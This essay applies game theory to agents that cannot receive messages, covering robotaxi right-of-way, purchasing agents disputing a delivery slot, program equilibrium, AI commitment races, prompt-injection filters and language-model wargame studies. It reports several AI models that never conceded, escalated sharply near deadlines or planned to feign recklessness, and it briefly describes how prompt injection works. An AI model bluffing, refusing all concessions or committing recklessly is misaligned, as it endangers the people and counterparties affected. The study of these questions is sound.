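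Templeton went further and proposed that an empty robotaxi with the right of way should very occasionally not yield to a driver who cuts in, and should brake just enough to keep the collision minor. If this happened once in 100 times and cutting in saved five seconds, a collision would need to delay the driver by only a little over eight minutes to cancel out the time saved. Exchanging insurance details would probably take longer than that.

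A reader replied that deliberately causing a crash is illegal and cited the doctrine of last clear chance. The other car might also be carrying children the robotaxi could not see. Templeton called the idea radical and did not want cars to use it against pedestrians.

Yet stopping is not always safe. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). A car that brakes suddenly for someone who gets in its way on purpose may also surprise the driver behind.

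Fines would deter people without any physical threat, and robotaxis already record what happens around them. If crossing illegally saves ten seconds and people value their time at $20 an hour, the benefit is less than six cents. A fine of about $60 would outweigh it even if the authorities caught only one offender in 1,000. Templeton suggests that companies could report only the worst repeat offenders.

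Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* considers automatic fines politically impossible in the West, because they would require mass surveillance and because several American states and cities have recently decriminalised jaywalking. It prefers social disapproval, perhaps with a loud alarm to embarrass the offender. Penalties could also make the roads less safe if they shifted the blame for collisions onto pedestrians, since manufacturers would then have less reason to design cars that avoid people who break the rules.

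Fixed priority rules would work best between robotaxis. For example, the rule could be that the car nearer to a passing place always reverses. Both cars could apply this rule without exchanging messages if they agreed on which was nearer. But a rule that suits most situations can be dangerous or useless in others. A police lieutenant in Austin complained that driverless cars obeyed traffic signals more reliably than they obeyed officers directing traffic. In *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (2026), Herger describes 23 Waymos queuing behind a van in San Francisco, apparently because they would not cross a double line. Ludwick had said almost a year earlier that Waymos could cross double lines.

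A priority rule also needs an exception for people who break it, like the one that eventually obliges a stand-on ship to get out of the way. Templeton describes Mobileye's driving rules, which include the principle that right of way is "given, not taken", so a robotaxi has to yield if another driver refuses to. The exception prevents crashes, but anyone who knows about it can still go first by refusing to give way.

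## Software agents that cannot receive messages

A robotaxi's sensors cover every direction, so it cannot plausibly have missed another car. But a software agent receives information only through the channels its designers give it, and they can leave one out.

Two companies each use a purchasing agent, a program that orders goods and books deliveries. Both agents have claimed the last morning slot at a depot. If neither withdraws by noon, the depot cancels both claims and neither company gets a delivery that day. If only one withdraws, it gets an afternoon slot. If both withdraw, the depot sends each company half a load in the morning. The payoffs form a game of Chicken: 4 for the morning slot, 3 for half a load, 2 for the afternoon slot and 0 for no delivery.

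Agent A can make or withdraw a claim, but it has no inbound channel, so neither agent B nor the depot can send it anything. This commits A to its claims if its program keeps every claim until a message reports a rival one, because no such message can arrive. Without that rule, A could still withdraw a claim, just as the blindfolded driver in Chicken could still brake.

### Four versions of the dispute

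If B knows how A works, it withdraws and takes the afternoon slot. A gets 4 and B gets 2.

If B does not know that A cannot receive messages, it may treat A as an ordinary rival and hold with probability 1/3, as in the symmetric equilibrium. A always holds, so both lose the delivery a third of the time. A expects 8/3, the same as if it were reachable, while B's expected payoff halves to 4/3. If B instead announces that it will hold, assumes that A has read the message and waits for A to withdraw, both get nothing.

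B may also suspect that A is only pretending to be unreachable. A pretender would keep the morning slot if B withdrew, and would give up just before noon if B held. As with the buyer's final offer, B should withdraw only if it puts the chance that A is really unreachable above 1/2. If B is more suspicious than that, it holds. Holding beats a pretender, but both sides lose the delivery if A really is unreachable.

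In the last version, B cannot receive messages either and runs the same kind of program. Neither agent learns of the other's claim, so neither yields and both get nothing every time. By comparison, two blindfolded drivers choosing at random would collide in only one of nine encounters.

| What B knows or can receive | What B does | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that A is unreachable | Withdraws | 4 | 2 |
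| Does not know | Holds a third of the time | 8/3 | 4/3 |
| Suspects a pretence, but thinks it unlikely | Withdraws | 4 | 2 |
| Thinks a pretence likely, and is right | Holds | 2 | 4 |
| Thinks a pretence likely, and is wrong | Holds | 0 | 0 |
| Cannot receive messages either | Holds | 0 | 0 |

### What the unreachable agent misses

A can win the morning slot and still leave its company worse off than if it had traded the slot away. Suppose the morning slot is worth $200 more than the afternoon one to A's company, but $1,000 more to B's. B could offer $600 for A to withdraw, and each company would gain $400. But A cannot receive the offer, so B gives way and each company misses out on the $400.

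An offer like this is also a good way to test whether an agent is only pretending to be unreachable. A reachable agent has to answer to collect the $600, which reveals that it can receive messages. If it stays silent to keep up the pretence, it gives up more than the slot is worth.

Promises are lost in the same way. B might offer to give up next week's slot, when A's company will need it more, in return for this week's. A cannot accept the offer, and next week it would not know that B owed it anything.

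The most important messages that A misses may be warnings about its own errors. A might have ordered 5,000 litres of milk instead of 500, or booked a delivery for a day when its own warehouse is closed. The depot's staff could spot the mistake but have no way to tell A. Being known to be unreachable raises A's expected payoff in a contested booking from 8/3 to 4, a gain of 4/3. If one booking in ten is contested, the average gain is about 0.13 per booking. If a mistake that a message would have prevented lowers A's payoff by 100, one such mistake in every 750 bookings cancels this gain.

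### How software differs from a person

It is hard to prove that a letter never arrived, but B's company might be able to confirm from A's code or settings that A has no inbound address. This would make it harder to pretend that A can't receive messages, and more convincing when it really can't. But B's company would also need to know that A is running that code and that nobody has changed the settings since.

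A's company, its principal, can often restore the channel or withdraw the claim itself, and B's company could telephone to ask for this. In that case B does not have the last clear chance, because A's company can still prevent the double cancellation. If B thinks the probability that A's company will answer and withdraw in time is above 1/2, B does better to hold. A's company could prevent this by making its bookings irrevocable, but then it could not correct its own mistakes.

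Two agents may also be copies of the same program. If each copy holds with probability *p*, each expects 3 − 3*p*², which is highest when *p* is zero. Copies that know they are facing each other should therefore both withdraw and take half a load each. A copy cannot hold alone if its twin makes the same choice, so it lacks an ordinary player's reason to hold when the other is going to withdraw. Always withdrawing works badly against anyone else, because a rival that knows the agent's policy will always hold, as people do with a car that always yields. A copy therefore needs some way to recognise another copy.

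### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and the programs can read each other before they act.

Tennenholtz's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two programmers are deciding whether to share disk space. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise, so both programs cooperate. This is a program equilibrium because if either programmer submitted a different program, the other's would defect, and the programmer who switched would gain nothing.

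The purchasing agents could use a similar program: "If the other program is the same as this one, withdraw. Otherwise, hold." If both companies submit it, each gets 3. If one company switches to a program that always holds, it gets 0, and if it switches to one that always withdraws, it gets 2. Both companies withdrawing is therefore an equilibrium here, unlike in ordinary Chicken.

That equilibrium is not the only one. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff an opponent could force on them. In the slot dispute that minimum is 2, so one agent holding while the other withdraws remains an equilibrium, and reading code does not settle which agent gives way. A program that always holds is unreachable even with full access to the other's code, because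 its action does not depend on that code. It still wins if the rival company knows about it and adapts.

Tennenholtz's program also fails if the two files differ by a single space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle". A mismatch is worse in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, where both programs defect, as ordinary players would anyway. In the slot dispute, a mismatch makes both programs hold, which is the worst outcome for both sides.

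One remedy is to compare what programs do instead of how they are written. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, builds on Tennenholtz's idea with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts what the other program will do against it and does the same. The small probability stops two such programs from predicting each other forever. In the slot dispute, a program with a 1 percent chance of withdrawing unconditionally would hold the other 99 percent of the time against a rival that always held, leaving the rival with an expected payoff of 0.04. This strongly deters the rival's company from submitting a program that always holds if the company knows about it beforehand, but both lose if it does not.

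Reading code is also harder in practice than in theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. In the paper's own game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose and a language model interprets them, so two strategies can recognise each other even if their wording differs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote the programs, and some of the programs parsed the opponent's code and adapted to it.

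Mathematical proof offers more certainty. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to prove what happens when any two programs from a library of eight interact. An AI agent produced some of the proofs. Two companies could in principle use this method to check that their purchasing agents would never both refuse to yield, as long as neither company changed its program afterwards.

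### The race to commit first

In a program game, both sides submit their programs before either sees the other's. If one company can publish its program first, it may publish one that always holds and leave the other to adapt. AI safety researchers have worried since at least 2009 that agents will hurry to do this, a problem now known as a commitment race. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its actions will give way once it learns of a binding commitment, because the alternative is worse.
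2. Other agents can predict this, so they gain by committing themselves before they learn of a commitment from anyone else.
3. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has found out much about the others or thought carefully about what to demand.
4. Two agents that do so may find that their demands are incompatible and that neither can back down.

The order in which agents learn things matters, not when they commit. An agent that commits at ten o'clock, unaware that its rival committed at nine, behaves as if it were first. An agent with no inbound channel never learns of a rival's commitment, so it never has a reason to give way to one.

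Software could make such races more dangerous, because a programmer can delete an agent's instructions for backing down, while people find it hard to bind themselves for life. Even agents designed only to get a fair deal can clash. Suppose two companies save $900 by sharing a lorry. One company's agent is programmed to reject anything less than an equal share, $450. The other company ordered twice as much, so its agent is programmed to reject anything less than two thirds, $600. The agents cannot agree, because their minimum demands add up to $1,050, which is more than the saving.

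The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may commit before either finds out, as the buyer's and seller's letters can cross in the post.

One reply is that a sensible agent would not always give in. Suppose B regards 3 as A's fair payoff. When A insists on the whole morning slot, B could give in with a probability just under 3/4. A's expected payoff would then be slightly less than 3 (4 × 3/4), so A would gain nothing by insisting. If A had already committed, B's expected payoff would fall from 2 to about 1.5, and about a quarter of such disputes would end with no delivery for either. B accepts this loss to remove the incentive for others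 to commit.

The policy works only on agents that know about it. In the discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, its author objects that a rival may have committed earlier, expecting B to follow some other policy. Telling the rival afterwards that its commitment was a mistake does not undo it. If the rival cannot receive messages, B cannot warn it beforehand either.

A second reply recommends the blindfold as a defence, because the race is pointless if neither agent can observe the other. But an agent that looks away alone also gains an advantage, so agents may also race to look away first.

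A compulsory waiting period would deal with crossed commitments more directly. Each agent would announce a provisional commitment, read the others' announcements, and then confirm or cancel its own. An agent that cannot receive messages could announce a commitment but would have no basis for deciding whether to cancel it. A registry could refuse to confirm a commitment unless the agent had acknowledged the competing ones.

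The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One example is a renegotiation program, which makes its usual demand but proposes a less harmful outcome if that demand leads to a conflict with another such program. If the two programs' proposals match, they accept that outcome. Two purchasing agents that were both still holding at 11:59 might agree to draw lots, which would be worth an average of 3 to each instead of 0.

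Making a clash less damaging could encourage recklessness. If an agent that always holds can expect a payoff of 3 from a clash, it has no reason ever to withdraw. The agenda therefore suggests that agents may agree to renegotiate only if doing so does not lead the other side to demand more.

A sceptic commenting on the agenda asked why powerful AIs would not work this out for themselves. The agenda's author expects they probably would, but worries that AIs or their developers might first make a commitment that rules it out. There is no generally accepted rule for when an agent should commit and when it should wait.

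### Unreachable by accident

Even designers with no interest in bargaining tactics have a good reason to make agents disregard outside messages, because a purchasing agent that obeys whatever it reads is easy to cheat. A competitor could send it a fake message from the depot telling it to withdraw. An attacker could hide instructions in an invoice or a web page, a technique known as prompt injection. A designer may therefore make the agent ignore instructions from anyone except its principal, or discard messages from unknown senders. This also protects the agent from threats, just as a family is protected from ransom demands if kidnappers know they cannot contact it.

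Such a filter can make an agent unreachable without anyone intending it. Suppose B sends A a message saying that it will hold. A's server receives the message and B gets a receipt, but the filter then discards the message as a possible manipulation. B wrongly concludes from the receipt that A knows. If both companies have bought their agents from the same supplier, neither agent can receive the other's messages, and neither company may realise it until the depot has cancelled both claims.

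Two recent experiments with language models involve the problem that such filters are meant to solve. Both use the stag hunt, a game in which players do best if they all choose the riskier option, hunting a stag. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), the agents take turns reporting a choice, their confidence in it and a reason. The software corrupts some of the reports, and the agents do not know how many or whose. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four players each broadcast one word before choosing. Everyone scores 10 if all four hunt the stag. Otherwise, stag hunters score 0 and hare hunters score 3.

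These last payoffs show what an agent can lose by trusting nobody. Hunting the stag is worthwhile if there is more than a 30 percent chance that all three others will hunt it too. If they choose independently, each must be at least 67 percent likely to join in. Honest messages from the others could easily make the agent that confident, but an agent that ignores all messages has to rely on its prior expectations.

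A filter can block instructions and still let facts through. The depot could publish a signed list of current claims, which A could read without accepting any message from B. A could also reply automatically that it does not act on messages from other buyers. This would be honest and would keep B from waiting for an answer. But B would also learn that nothing it says will affect A, so if A's claims stand by default, A gets the morning slot. Other companies would then have a commercial reason to install the same filter and send the same reply.

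### Learning agents that make others yield

An agent can also learn to stop responding. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, had pairs of simple learning programs play repeated rounds of Chicken, adjusting their behaviour after each one. Each program scored 30 if both swerved and −30 if they crashed. If only one swerved, it scored 0 and the other scored 40. Each program could predict how the other would play against it. Its policy consisted of four probabilities: the probability that it used the prediction, and the probabilities that it swerved if it expected the other to swerve, if it expected the other to go straight, and if it made no prediction.

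When the programs ignored each other's learning, one ended up always going straight and the other always swerving. Small differences in their random starting points determined which one swerved. Hutter then used two methods, LOLA and SOS, that let a program account for how its opponent would change in response. A setting controlled how large a change the program expected.

When an SOS program with this setting at 3 played one with it at 1, the first gradually stopped using its predictions and always went straight, while the second learned to swerve almost every time. The winner scored close to 40 and the loser 0. Hutter compares the winning strategy to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The winner's channel still worked, but its choices no longer depended on what its opponent would do, and the opponent could detect this and adapt.

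A higher setting did not always win. The table shows average scores for LOLA programs after 1,000 rounds of learning, over 100 runs.

| Program's setting | Score against 1 | Score against 3 | Score against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 |

The middle setting did well against both of the others but averaged only about 21 against itself, below the 30 each would get if both swerved. With simplified versions of the two methods and high settings, both programs could end up going straight because each predicted that its refusal to swerve would make the other swerve. The same methods usually led to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so the problem came from the dispute over who should yield.

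These programs had 1,000 rounds to learn, and their crashes did no harm. A purchasing agent might face a particular rival only once. Its designers could train it in simulation, but its policy would then suit the simulated rivals, and it might meet a real one as stubborn as itself.

### Language models that do not back down

Language models' training text includes descriptions of Chicken, so they do not need to learn the game by playing it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how three models handle threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, lasting 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war,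 and their choices did not have to match their announcements.

Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, from alerts to strikes, for which their next move was known, and after 18 percent of those that used tactical nuclear weapons or worse. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

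Leaving the last clear chance to the other side works only if the other side will take it. However, Payne did not test how the models respond to a rival that cannot back down, because they could announce intentions but not bind themselves to them. Every game also had a winner, and 86 percent ended in a knockout, so a model that conceded may have had little to gain, unlike a purchasing agent that can still get the afternoon slot.

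GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other models when there was no time limit, but won 75 percent of its games with a deadline. It usually showed restraint in the open-ended games and escalated sharply when it was about to run out of time. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The result is still a reason not to assume that an agent that gives way when it has plenty of time will also give way just before a deadline.

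The simulation also included accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and informed only that model. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games. Some models planned to exploit the accident by letting the opponent think they were reckless. An agent that can receive messages may therefore get no explanation of an accident, or may have good reason to doubt the one it gets.

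### What happens when both sides can talk

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared games with and without messages. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Four models, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini, each played 20 games in every version, for a total of 320 games. War broke out in 65 percent of the two-agent games without messages and 42.5 percent of those in which both agents could post public messages. It also broke out in 81.3 percent of games with three agents, and in all the games in which two agents knew there would be exactly ten periods.

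An agent did worst if it did nothing while the other attacked, and less badly if both attacked. An agent that expected an attack therefore did better to attack than to yield, so the game was not Chicken.

Messages mainly prevented wars in which both sides attacked:

| How the game ended | Without messages, out of 80 games | With messages, out of 80 games |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacked | 27 | 7 |
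| One attacked | 25 | 27 |
| Peace | 28 | 46 |

One-sided attacks were about as common as before. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed cooperation and its opponent replied that it was attacking immediately. Other GPT-5 agents suggested that each side announce any attack one period in advance, which could not work if the other side could not receive the announcement.

Surprisingly, almost all the wars started in the first period, when, according to Chupilkin's description of the rules, no agent had yet received a message. There were 51 first-period wars without messaging and 33 with it. Much of the reduction must therefore have come from agents knowing that they could communicate, not from anything the other side said. An agent that wrongly believes its channel is working might show the same restraint, at least at first.

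### The missing experiment

Chupilkin turned messages on or off for both agents together. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), both sides also send and receive one short sentence before they choose. There seem to be no published experiments that remove or delay only one side's messages in a game like Chicken.

The closest study is *Sanzaru* (2026), in which several language models work together on a bomb. One cannot hear, one cannot see and one cannot speak, and their instructions explain who can receive what. The test measures how often a model sends a message through a channel it has been told the receiver cannot use. This matters for the purchasing agents because B may know that A is unreachable and still act as if its messages were getting through. But the models in *Sanzaru* appear to share a goal, so none gains by being hard to reach.

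A better test would use the delivery slot with its payoffs stated in full. Pairs of agents would play under six conditions:

1. Both can send and receive messages.
2. A cannot receive messages, and B knows it.
3. A cannot receive messages, and B does not know it.
4. B knows only the probability that A cannot receive messages.
5. Neither can receive messages.
6. B's messages reach A only after the last moment at which A can withdraw.

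Within each condition, the experimenters should vary whether A knows if it can receive messages and whether its claim stands unless it acts. The first comparison would separate being unreachable from believing that one is, a distinction that Chupilkin's first-period results suggest may be important. The second would separate unreachability from commitment. If A wins only when its claim stands by default, being unreachable does not give it an advantage by itself.

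Such a test does not need to be large. If the true rate of double cancellation were 1/9 in the first condition and 1/3 in the third, about 54 games in each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Chupilkin ran 80 per version. But repeated games between the same two models are not fully independent, so the experimenters would need several models and several wordings of the instructions. They should also include human players, since people may resent a rival who has cut them off, or forgive one whose channel has failed.
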